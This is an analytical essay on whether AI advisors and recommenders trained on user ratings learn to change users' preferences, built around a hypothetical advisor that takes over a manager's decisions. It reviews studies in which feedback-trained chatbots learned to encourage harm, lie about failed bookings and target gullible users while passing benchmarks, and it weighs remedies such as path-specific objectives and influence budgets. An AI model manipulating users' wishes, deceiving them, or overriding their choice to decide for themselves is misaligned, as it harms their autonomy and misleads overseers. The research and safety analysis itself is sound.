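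*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a related experiment on video, run during the 2024 US election campaign with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. The researchers' algorithm matched each participant with five creators, and some participants had quiz incentives to follow them. Those who followed progressive-minded creators became more politically engaged and moved to the left on policy. A placebo group was encouraged to follow non-political creators instead, which helps separate the effect of the content from that of more time on social media. The experiment shows that sustained exposure to recommended creators can change opinions, but it does not test the effect of a platform's own ranking, because the researchers decided which creators to promote.

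### Which claims have evidence

The claim that recommendations change people has the best support, with some qualifications. The X experiment randomly assigned the feeds and found changes in political opinion, the creators experiment also found changes, and the Facebook study found none. The changes were mostly in opinions, which combine beliefs with wants. Someone who comes to rank crime above health care may want different things from her government, or she may have been persuaded that crime is rising. The laboratory work shows that recommendations change ratings and prices, which systems learn from, but not necessarily that they change the underlying tastes.

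Training rewards such changes in the simulations, where the researchers built in the effect, and the theorem about long horizons implies that it does so wherever people become easier to please. The evidence for real platforms is indirect. Companies have used the relevant methods. Kasirzadeh and Evans mention that Facebook had begun to build reinforcement learning into its recommendations, and Carroll and colleagues cite similar work led by YouTube and Meta, with significant gains in performance. On X, the algorithmic feed increased engagement and also shifted opinions. But the experiment varied only the feed, so it doesn't show whether the new opinions made people more engaged. The algorithm may have chosen more absorbing posts, with the shift in opinions as a by-product. These studies don't estimate how much of the engagement on X came from changed opinions, whereas 77 of the 101 points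 Mara's advisor earns come from her changed preference.

None of these studies shows that a system in use has learned to change people's preferences in order to earn more from them later. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice had yet to be measured. The X experiment has since measured an influence but not the reason for it, and a ranking that optimised only for the next click could have produced the same result. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), an audit of YouTube's news recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign, found that the algorithm was more likely to recommend content by politicians from ideologically extreme parties. It suggests that their way of communicating often suits a ranking based on engagement. Such a ranking can favour these videos because people watch them now, without taking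 into account what those people will want later.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's criterion would settle the matter in principle, but it requires a company to retrain its recommender in a world where recommendations don't affect anyone. A more practical sign would be a pattern like the one in their simulation, where the system repeatedly shows people things they rarely click, loses engagement for a while, and then gains more than it lost. An outside audit could find this pattern if it followed the same users for long enough, but it would miss influence that increases engagement immediately.

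### From feeds to advice about delegation

None of these experiments measured whether people came to want to hand over decisions, so anything they imply about Mara's advisor is an inference. The simulations apply most directly, because they depend on how the reward is structured and not on what the user is choosing. If managers became easier to please once they had delegated, an advisor that learned from their ratings over many months would be in much the same position as a recommender that learned from clicks.

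That condition may be much weaker in reality than in the example, where a single month of takeover is certain to change Mara. An effect of about 5 percentage points on X means that most people would have given the same answer under either feed. Suppose that a month of takeover converts a manager only with probability *q*, and that the advisor goes back to supporting her if it fails. The advisor gives up 4 points in January for a chance to gain 3 points in each of the remaining 11 months, so trying is worthwhile only if 33*q* is more than 4, or *q* is above about 12%. If *q* were 4.7%, the size of one of the effects on X, the advisor would do better to keep supporting her all year, but over 30 months it would do better to try. Small effects on each person therefore weaken the incentive considerably, but a long enough relationship restores it. The figure from X concerns opinions after seven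 weeks with a feed, and nobody knows whether the chance of converting a manager is higher or lower.

The advisor might change Mara's preferences more than a feed changes its users' views, or less. It can address her own objections to delegating, while a feed can only select from what other people have posted. She also sees the advisor as an expert on her department, and Adomavicius and colleagues found that how much a recommendation influences people depends on how reliable they think the system is. But political opinions may be easier to change than a manager's attachment to her own job, and Mara sees the consequences of the advisor's decisions every week. People who change their minds about the Trump investigations don't get such feedback.

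The most relevant finding for Mara seems to be that seven weeks without X's algorithm did not undo its apparent effect. Her example assumes that her new preference is permanent, which looks like its least realistic part. The effect on X may have lasted less because opinions had become fixed than because people had followed new accounts in the meantime, which would go on supplying similar posts in a chronological feed. Similarly, after a manager had delegated for a year, her staff would be used to taking their questions to the advisor, and suppliers would be used to dealing with it. If her company removed the advisor, these arrangements would still be there, and so might her wish to delegate.

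## Whether language-model assistants lead users to hand over more

Developers can train a chat assistant on users' ratings, much as they train a recommender on clicks. Researchers have studied most parts of Mara's story separately, some with simulated users and some with real ones.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chat models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. After each round of conversations, they trained the chat model to give more answers like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones, then collected a new round. Most experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely.

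The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly when it encouraged them, so it learned to do so. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip and got an error message that the user couldn't see. It learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to make the user doubt whether the trip was a good idea.

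In a third setting, closer to Mara's case, a user who is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoke, asks for advice. The simulated user then acts, and the outcome affects the user's ratings for the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues designed the simulation so that users enjoyed the harmful action. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. As with the January takeover, the early step led to higher reward because it changed the person's later ratings. But the researchers call this setup unrealistic, and they built the reward for bad advice into the simulation, much as Kasirzadeh and Evans built polarization into theirs.

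Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users in which only 2% would. The model learned to recognise these users from background information in the conversation and encouraged drug use only with them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the background did not describe them as gullible.

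Mara's ratings show why training can reward such targeting. Suppose 100 managers use the advisor, and only two would come to prefer delegation after a month of takeover. The other 98 would keep rating takeover at 2 and support at 6. Over a year:

- supporting everyone earns 100 × 72 = 7,200 points;
- taking over from everyone earns 98 × 24 + 2 × 101 = 2,554;
- taking over from only the two earns 98 × 72 + 2 × 101 = 7,258.

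The targeted policy scores best if the advisor can tell which two managers to pick. It raises the average score per manager by less than 1%, so a vendor who tracked only the average would probably not notice the change.

Standard tests can miss this too. Williams and colleagues tested their models on public benchmarks for toxic language and for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored no differently from the original.

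The researchers tried two remedies, with mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of the total, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings, but the booking chatbot stopped lying about its bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead, which is harder to detect. A filter that caught outright takeovers might similarly miss an advisor that mentioned every Friday how much time Mara could save.

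The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when the user's background made that hard to argue. This resembles the sincere advisor, which came to believe during training that managers want to be relieved of their decisions. But written reasoning is weak evidence of motive, because it may not reflect how the model produced its answer.

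The experiments involved no real users, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training became unstable and didn't make harmful behaviour significantly more common. They attribute this to their training method and expect longer horizons to matter more as methods improve. These experiments are evidence that training language models on ratings can produce manipulation, but not yet that a longer horizon makes it worse.

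### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company listed emotional over-reliance among its safety concerns.

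Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal.

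The same kind of evidence also helped the update pass its final checks. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead after good results in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. A developer who tested Mara's advisor this way would have the same difficulty, because after a few months managers who had been through a takeover would report being happier than managers who had received support.

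The episode shows that ratings from real users can help push a widely used model towards pleasing people. It doesn't show that the model changed what anyone wanted, since a flattering answer can satisfy a user's existing wish for approval. The update also wasn't in use long enough to reveal much about lasting changes.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This could reduce flattery that people eventually tire of, just as a longer horizon discourages clickbait. It might not help Mara, whose advisor gets more reward for supporting her if reward is counted over one or two months, but more for taking over if it is counted over three months or longer. If the long-term measure is her own satisfaction, which the takeover changes, weighting it more heavily strengthens the advisor's incentive to take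 over.

### What people hand over to Claude

To see what people already delegate, Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They had a Claude model rate each conversation's potential to disempower the user as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings in a check. They mostly measured potential because they could rarely tell from a transcript whether someone had acted against their own values.

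The most common severe kind, in which Claude could give someone a seriously distorted picture of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

The category closest to Mara's case covers people who hand value-laden decisions or actions to Claude. In a typical example, a user asks what to text a romantic interest, and Claude supplies the exact wording, the emojis and a time to send it. The user sends the message almost unchanged and returns for the next one. Some users asked Claude to think for them. Users still sent the messages themselves, but this fits the broader sense of delegation, in which a person adopts an AI's recommendation with little checking.

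Users mostly initiated this. They asked what to say or do, and they usually accepted the answer. They most often made a series of similar requests in a conversation, though in many conversations the requests concerned increasingly important decisions. This is some evidence that Claude doesn't typically persuade reluctant users within one conversation. But the researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not have seen a change like Mara's, which took a month.

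*Who's in Charge?* also includes a longer record, drawn from more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that period, even within the topics where it was already most common. People may have been learning to hand over more, but the mix of people giving ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The researchers say they cannot attribute the rise to any single cause.

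### Approval, regret and the wish to defer

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, whether the risk concerned their beliefs, their value judgments or their actions. A developer that trained directly on these ratings could therefore reward behaviour that creates this risk.

Approval was more mixed in conversations that contained signs of actual harm. It was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted value judgments that weren't theirs. These users often expressed regret. In the main sample, for example, some people sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote that it hadn't sounded like them. But approval was above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Most such users in the main sample still held the belief.

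Low ratings therefore discourage only the harm that people notice. A manager who regretted a takeover would give it a low rating, and training would make the assistant less likely to repeat it. Mara has no regrets in December, so her approval would count in favour of the takeover, although she would have objected to it in January.

The ratings are also limited because people choose whether to rate a conversation and rate it as a whole, so we can't tell how the same users would have rated a different answer. Developers would usually build a preference model from human judgements before training on such data. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested whether one such model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, also favoured disempowering ones.

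The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 32 answers to each. They then selected the answers that the preference model scored highest, from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering answers barely changed as the sets grew, whereas it would have risen if the preference model had strongly favoured them. The preference model sometimes chose a disempowering answer over an alternative, but it neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much overall. This is more reassuring than the raw ratings, though the researchers warn that the model they used to classify the answers was unreliable. It sometimes classified two answers with the same advice differently because one added a phrase such as "you know best".

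Sharma and colleagues add that the high approval may reflect a robust human desire to defer. This would matter a great deal for Mara's case, because an assistant that satisfies an existing wish has not created it. Many people in the study asked for instructions without prompting from Claude, but they may have acquired the wish in earlier conversations with Claude or another assistant. Someone who always wanted to be told what to do and someone who learned to want it could produce the same transcript, so researchers would need to know what people wanted before they started using an assistant to tell the two apart.

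### A month with a friendlier assistant

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured what people wanted beforehand. They recruited 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned how strongly each person's chatbot sought a relationship, and set that strength by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activations or subtracting it. At one extreme the chatbot joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences, and at the other it was cold and formal.

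At the end, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions expressed a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used the relationship-avoiding ones, by 5.83 points on a 100-point scale after adjusting for their answers at the start. They also scored 2.71 points higher on reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice and using its information. In a companion study, a single conversation with the chatbot had no detectable effect on the intention to seek AI companionship a month later, so the effect may require repeated use.

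While the wish for companionship grew, the relationship-seeking versions lost some of their appeal. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions after the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People rated the two kinds about equally helpful throughout. The relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. About 23% of all participants became more attached to their chatbot while liking it less. This pattern was more common among users of the relationship-seeking versions, by about one person in every 23.

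In Mara's case, by contrast, the new wish makes her rate the advisor more highly. Kirk and colleagues found that people can want something more while enjoying it less, so the best system by one measure may not be the best by the other. If the gap in ratings kept closing at the same rate, it would disappear after about 31 sessions, and the relationship-avoiding assistant would have the higher total rating after about 60. Training an assistant on people's enjoyment over a long enough period would therefore favor less friendliness, while training it on whether they came back might favor more, assuming that people act on their intentions. The choice of measure could matter as much as the length of the training period considered.

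A moderately relationship-seeking chatbot had the strongest effects. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and the median 2025 model was a little more than halfway from their unmodified chatbot to this moderate version. So the mechanism is not confined to unusually affectionate companion apps, although the experiment did not test current assistants directly.

The trial is more about companionship than delegation. Someone who looks forward to talking to a chatbot in the evening may never let it decide anything for her. The reliance score comes closer to measuring delegation, but people can act on advice and still make up their own minds. The score also depended more on the topic than on the chatbot's manner. People assigned to talk about emotional and personal matters scored 8.61 points higher than those assigned to discuss UK politics, and the gap widened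 over the month. This may be partly because conversations about one's own life offer more advice to act on than those about government policy.

### Five days of advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a shorter experiment at Google DeepMind. It analysed data from 992 people who spent 15 to 20 minutes a day, for five days, asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships with other people. One version of the chatbot had no information about them, another had a record of their earlier conversations, and a third had a summary of a questionnaire they had filled in.

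With all three versions, people became a little more inclined each day to accept and act on the chatbot's advice. They also felt closer to it and found it more competent and useful. The researchers attribute these changes mainly to repeated use, not to personalisation. At first, people were less inclined to accept advice from the two personalised versions, perhaps because they found it intrusive that a chatbot seemed to know them.

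These increases are not clear evidence that the chatbot changed anyone's preferences. Every participant used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group that only answered the same questions for five days. People also came to see the chatbot as more competent, so their greater openness to its advice may reflect a change in their beliefs about it rather than in their preferences.

After the five days, people who had used the version without personalisation or the version with a memory said they were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. People who had used the questionnaire version did not show this decline. Hayek thought that other people's example would protect consumers from any single producer. If regular use of an assistant makes people less willing to consult anyone else, they have less of this protection against the assistant's influence. Mara, for example,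 would be less likely to hear from a colleague who still enjoyed choosing her own suppliers.

### Whether assistants favour AI in their advice

An assistant could also encourage delegation without any influence incentive, because its training gave it a high opinion of AI. Two papers from 2026 give different impressions of how much models do this.

Trabelsi and colleagues collected open-ended recommendations from 11 models, and AI appeared in about 75% of the lists. It appeared in nearly all the lists on studies and start-ups but only 41% of those on investments. The researchers call this prominence rather than bias because nobody knows how often AI should appear.

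Compared with official records, the models overestimated salaries by 11% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. They also overestimated the number of degrees and other qualifications that AI programmes awarded, by about 28% more than for similar computing programmes. All 11 models' estimates favoured AI in both comparisons.

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* reports that in 2024, many models often chose an algorithm over a human expert even when the algorithm had been right half the time and the expert 90% of the time. In a January 2026 repeat of the test, newer models were much better at choosing whichever had the stronger record, and their remaining preference for algorithms was small and of borderline statistical significance. When asked directly whom they trusted, however, the newer models rated algorithms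 above humans more often than the older ones had.

Both findings could be right if a model overrates AI when it has only general impressions to go on but follows the evidence when it has a clear record of who did better. Mara's advisor would have such a record for purchases with known prices but probably not for hiring or strategy, where its general opinion of AI might affect its advice more. This is an inference, because the two papers tested opinions about AI careers, AI programmes and algorithms in general. A more direct test would have managers ask an assistant whether it should choose their suppliers, and would vary how well the managers had been choosing them.

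### More trust, similar decisions

Trusting an AI advisor does not necessarily change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, discussed it with another participant, or decided alone.

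People rated the AI advisor as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human one, by about 0.9 standard deviations each, and also as more sycophantic. By the researchers' measure, it affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. Yet the average donation was £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

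This is only weak evidence that the AI had no effect. The data were about 2.4 times as likely if AI advice made no difference as under the alternative tested, so the advice may still have modestly reduced giving. The conversations with the AI also lasted only about four minutes on average, and nobody had told it to persuade anyone.

The recommendations may explain part of the result. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.7, close to the human advisors' £35.9. Maier and colleagues interpret this as the model accommodating each user's point of view.

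Unlike a sycophantic assistant, which tends to agree with its user, Mara's advisor changes her to suit the way it earns its ratings. In January, a sycophantic assistant would probably tell her that she was right to make her own decisions. Sycophancy could therefore offer some protection against a takeover in the short term, but over a longer period it could also increase the trust that makes delegation attractive.

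In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, talking with an AI for five minutes made people more likely to choose an AI for their next conversation. Even if one short exchange changes little, an AI may have more opportunities to influence people's decisions if they return often.

### A trial of the whole sequence

None of these studies follows an assistant that encourages people to want to delegate and then takes on the work they hand over. Kirk and colleagues measured a change in people's desire for companionship, not in their desire to delegate. Sharma and colleagues observed people delegating, but not how they came to want to. Williams and colleagues trained models that influenced users, but the users were simulated.

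A trial of the full sequence could recruit managers who make the same kind of decision every week, such as ordering stock for a shop. Before anyone used the advisor, the researchers would measure three things for each manager:

- how accurate she thinks her own orders and the advisor's would be;
- how well she orders without help;
- how much money she would give up to keep making the decision herself, if the advisor did exactly as well as she did.

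The last question would measure her preference for control. The researchers could make it realistic by occasionally carrying out the choice and paying accordingly.

They would then randomly assign the managers to one of three advisors for a month. The first would lay out options and let the manager decide. The second would make the decisions and present this as the better arrangement. The third would also leave the decisions to her but show her an accurate comparison of its results with her own. The third group is needed because a manager may want to delegate after a takeover simply because she has seen that the advisor orders well. Afterward, the researchers would give everyone the same accurate figures and measure again how much each manager would give up to keep the decision. If managers in the takeover group would now give up less than those in the other groups, and their beliefs and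 skills were similar, this would be good evidence of a preference shift.

For the next five months, each manager would choose at the start of the month whether to delegate, and the advisor would do as she asked. Monthly ratings would provide measured values for the four numbers in Mara's example. The researchers could also estimate the probability that a month of takeover converts a manager. With Mara's ratings, a takeover raises the advisor's expected total rating over a year only if that probability is above about 12%, so the estimate would help show whether the incentive matters in practice.

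The trial could detect an effect of that size with a few hundred people. Suppose 20% of the managers who had received support chose to delegate, and the takeover raised this to 32%. By the standard formula, about 210 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise of 5 percentage points, similar to the effects on political opinions in the X experiment, would require about 1,100 in each group.

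In the final stage, the researchers would remove the advisor for a month and then repeat all the measurements to find out whether managers still wanted to delegate. They would also tell managers how the advisor had tried to influence them and ask whether they were glad that it had. Managers should answer without the advisor's help, since it may have shaped how they think about the year.

This would show whether the advisor could gain by changing people's wishes, but not whether training would lead it to do so. To test this, researchers could use the trial's results to build simulated managers that respond as the real ones did. They could train one advisor on the ratings for a single month and another on the total for six months, then see which was more likely to take over from managers who preferred to decide for themselves. The simulated managers' reactions would be based on measurements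 of real people, whereas Williams and colleagues had to choose how their simulated users would react.

The trial would raise an ethical problem, because one group's advisor would deliberately try to change what people wanted, perhaps permanently. Participants would have to agree to this in advance, and the researchers would need to limit the stakes and watch for harm, as Kirk and colleagues did in their study. But a manager who knew her advisor might try to make her want to delegate would probably resist more than one who did not, so the trial could underestimate the effect of a commercial advisor that came with no such warning.

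## Whether the incentive can be removed without making the advisor useless

Even if the trial showed that managers become easier to please once an advisor has taken over, a developer could try to remove the advisor's incentive to exploit this. Two methods have fairly clear drawbacks. The penalty on preference shifts cut engagement by about 30% in simulation, and a short horizon does not address influence that is rewarded immediately. Researchers have also proposed leaving out part of the reward, rationing influence, asking users later how things turned out, or asking them before anything changes.

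### Cutting one path to the reward

The advisor earns 101 points from a year of takeover, 77 of them only because Mara's preference has changed. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training a system on a reward that excludes such points.

The developer first marks part of the world as "delicate", which means that it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical for a company even to rank them. For Mara's advisor, the delicate variable is her preference. A path-specific objective keeps the direct effect of the advisor's actions on her ratings and removes the effect that runs through that preference:

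1. The developer chooses a default way of acting, here support.
2. A model predicts how Mara's preference would develop from now on if the advisor acted in the default way.
3. Training scores each possible action by this predicted preference, whatever the action would really do to her.

The prediction is that Mara would keep her January preference, so a year of takeover scores 24 and a year of support scores 72. The advisor may be able to foresee that a takeover would change her mind, but it gains nothing from the change.

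Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to make the prediction. The most principled is to simulate a policy that people already trust. If that is impossible, the developer can use a rule for how preferences usually develop, or assume that they will stay as they are. Each prediction starts from what the person wants at the time, so the advisor can respond to changes it did not seek. If a promotion led Mara to prefer delegating in July, the advisor would take over in July. If the advisor replaced another one in February that had already taken over her decisions, it would keep making them, whereas the penalized advisor would hand them back.

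A small experiment illustrates both properties. An agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, because the objective scores the short way as if the person were still on the path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a penalty for pushing would also work here. Their method is meant for cases such as preferences, where nobody knows how to specify the penalty.

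In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used the simulated recommender of Krueger and colleagues, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users become more interested in whatever the system shows them, and those who get good recommendations come back more often. Farquhar's team treated the users' interests as delicate but let the system build loyalty. Path-specific training slowed the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and it increased training time by less than 15%.

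Removing the incentive did not stop users' interests from drifting. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, because users came to like what they saw. An accurate recommender shows each user the same topics more often, so it changes their interests faster, whether or not it has an incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues therefore consider their method safe only where the delicate variable is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but not when someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people encounter influences in many directions, which resembles Hayek's argument about consumers.

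Mara's preference isn't stable, since a single month of takeover always changes it. If a path-specific advisor took over by mistake in one month out of twenty, within a year it would have changed the preferences of about 46% of managers like her, and none of them would change back. The preference can also change as a side effect. If she had rated her first month of takeover at 7, takeover would score 84 against 72 for support, so the advisor would take over even with no incentive to change her preference.

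The developer must also decide what to mark as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. Suppose Mara underestimates the advisor's accuracy. If the developer treats her beliefs as delicate, the advisor gets no reward for correcting them, so it would have little reason to show her how its purchases compared with hers. If the developer treats only her preferences as delicate, the advisor may gain by exaggerating its accuracy. A separate penalty for false statements might help, but it would not cover true statements chosen to mislead.

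Experiments alone generally cannot isolate an effect that travels along one path over several steps, so the developer needs a simulation or strong assumptions, and some way of observing what Mara wants. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can be interpreted as creating an agent that does not intend to affect the delicate variable, but an advisor without that intention is not necessarily trying to do what Mara wants.

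### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* assumes that AI systems will inevitably influence people's preferences. It criticises the ParetoUD test, which requires approval from every possible preference, as too conservative, and proposes allowing a limited amount of influence instead.

The limit, called bounded influence, compares Mara's expected preference under the advisor's policy with her expected preference under a baseline policy. If Δ(*t*) is the distance between the two at time *t*, the policy must satisfy both of these conditions:

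- Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, where *B* is the budget for the whole period;
- Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every *t*, where δ is the largest shift allowed.

To apply this to Mara, we can place her preference on a scale from 0, where she wants to decide for herself, to 1, where she wants to hand decisions over. With a year of support as the baseline, she stays at 0. A takeover moves her to 1 by the end of the month, and each month-end at which she is still there uses one unit of the budget. If δ is at least 1, the advisor with the highest total rating behaves as follows:

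| Budget *B* | What the advisor does | Total rating for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 | Supports her all year | 72 |
| 3 | Takes over in October | 74 |
| 6 | Takes over in July | 83 |
| 12 | Takes over in January | 101 |

The budget therefore prevents the takeover if it is small enough and otherwise postpones it. Any δ less than 1 is small enough, because Mara moves the whole distance in one month.

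*Constructive Alignment* presents δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula as written compares Mara with how she would have been under the baseline, not with how she was a month earlier. It therefore limits how far she can be from the baseline at any time. A true speed limit would also need the total budget, because an advisor that moved her a twentieth of the way each month would otherwise convert her completely in 20 months. With a budget of 3, it would have to stop after June, when she was 30% of the way there.

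Comparing expected preferences leaves another gap, because a takeover that would completely change a manager can pass if it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a takeover has a one-in-five chance of converting a manager, and the advisor returns to support if it fails. The expected shift is then 0.2, so a January attempt uses 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 units and would pass with *B* at 3 and δ at 0.25. It would also be worth trying, because the expected gain is 33 × 0.2 − 4 = 2.6 points.

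*Constructive Alignment* proposes four more constraints, which would exclude some of these cases. The advisor must not make a person's factual beliefs less accurate, and it should preserve her options when it is unsure what she wants. The person must also endorse the outcome under the preferences she ends up with, as Mara does. The fourth constraint limits conflict between layers of preference, such as passing wants and a person's idea of who she is. This might rule out an advisor that led Mara to enjoy delegating while she still believed managers should make their own decisions. But the advisor could also remove the conflict by changing that belief.

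*Constructive Alignment* leaves open the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline, and says that these choices involve value judgements. A vendor that charged per decision would want a large budget. Mara would probably set it near zero in January and raise it in February, so a budget she could change at any time would not protect her. The baseline matters as much as the size of the budget. For education, the paper suggests comparing the system's influence with that of a human tutor. For Mara, the comparison might be with a good human mentor, who could have persuaded her to delegate some decisions. The paper also warns that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination.

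Someone must also measure the shift in preferences, which the system would have to infer from choices, ratings and conversation. Asking people what they want can change what they want, and *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people's answers varied with whether they chose, rated or priced the same options. A monthly question about whether Mara would like to delegate more might give her the idea.

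Group averages are easier to measure. In a study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues asked 981 people to talk with an AI for five minutes a day for 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans only when conversations turned personal. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that, in a month-long study with the same kinds of conversation, preference for AI rose by 11.6% and preference for humans fell by 10.3% among people assigned to daily personal conversations, while people assigned to non-personal topics hardly changed. Nobody had instructed the AI to act as an emotional supporter. These preferences were self-reported and may not match behaviour. The figures also describe groups, whereas a budget for Mara would require knowing how much of her own change the advisor had caused.

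### Asking later how it turned out

Developers could also leave the advisor free to influence people and improve how they score the results. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one opt-in mode designed for users' long-term well-being. In this mode, the system would contact willing users days or weeks after a conversation and ask about outcomes such as regret and progress towards their goals. Developers would use the answers to evaluate the system and, once researchers had validated them, to train it.

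Such answers are scarce and slow to arrive, so Anderson and colleagues describe less demanding substitutes. Developers could score single replies for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. They could also train a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The most demanding method is to compare whole conversations and prefer those that end with less regret.

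Asking people later should help with harm that they come to recognise. A question a week later would identify more of the users who regretted sending Claude's messages than a rating given on the spot. Suppose a vendor asks each manager in December whether she regrets the year, and deducts 40 points from the advisor's score if she does. If a manager had given the same ratings as Mara but regretted the takeover, the total would fall from 101 to 61, below the 72 for support.

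Mara doesn't regret the takeover, so the advisor keeps its 101. If it could also influence how managers look back on the year, perhaps by writing them a flattering summary in December, the deduction would give it a 40-point incentive to do so. Final reward has the same weakness.

Measures that do not depend on a user's approval are harder to manipulate in this way. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, recommend established psychological scales, including those for dependence and for confidence in one's own abilities. Developers could use the results to set limits on training or include them in the reward. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that elapsed time matters, since ten troubling remarks in one conversation may be mere curiosity, while the same ten spread over ten weeks may suggest a serious problem. Ten offers to take over Mara's budget would be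 a nuisance in one afternoon, but over ten weeks they could gradually wear her down.

The scales also have weaknesses. Studies that follow people for months lose participants, and participants may behave differently because they know researchers are watching. Mitchell and colleagues consider a model's estimates of someone's psychological state from their messages to be only weak approximations. A dependence scale might also give the same score to a manager whose advisor wore her down and to one who delegated after careful thought.

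Another option is to score the advisor by goals that Mara sets in January, such as spending less on supplies by December and still being able to prepare the budget herself. If the advisor took over her work for the year, it could fail the second goal even if she had come to like the arrangement. But Mitchell and colleagues note that people's goals can change considerably over months, and an advisor tied to the old ones would ignore her promotion. Anderson and colleagues would let users change their goals at any time, to avoid paternalism. By February, though, Mara would want to delegate the budget and would delete that goal.

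### Asking before the role changes

Anderson and colleagues also want users to choose an assistant's role. A "concierge" does what the user asks, a "collaborator" thinks the problem through with her, and a "coach" challenges her. Mara's advisor begins roughly as a collaborator and turns itself into something like a concierge. A simple rule would require the advisor to get Mara's explicit consent before changing its role.

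In January Mara would refuse, so the takeover would not happen. The rule adds little burden, since a manager who wants to delegate only has to say so. It also doesn't require measuring preferences or predicting how they would have developed.

However, it still gives the advisor a reason to seek consent. Suppose the advisor spends January to March bringing up the budget late at night, and Mara rates those months at 5 instead of 6. In April she agrees to a takeover, which the advisor has by then led her to want, and she rates each remaining month at 9. The total is 3 × 5 + 9 × 9 = 96, well above the 72 from a full year at 6, so the advisor does better by influencing her before she consents.

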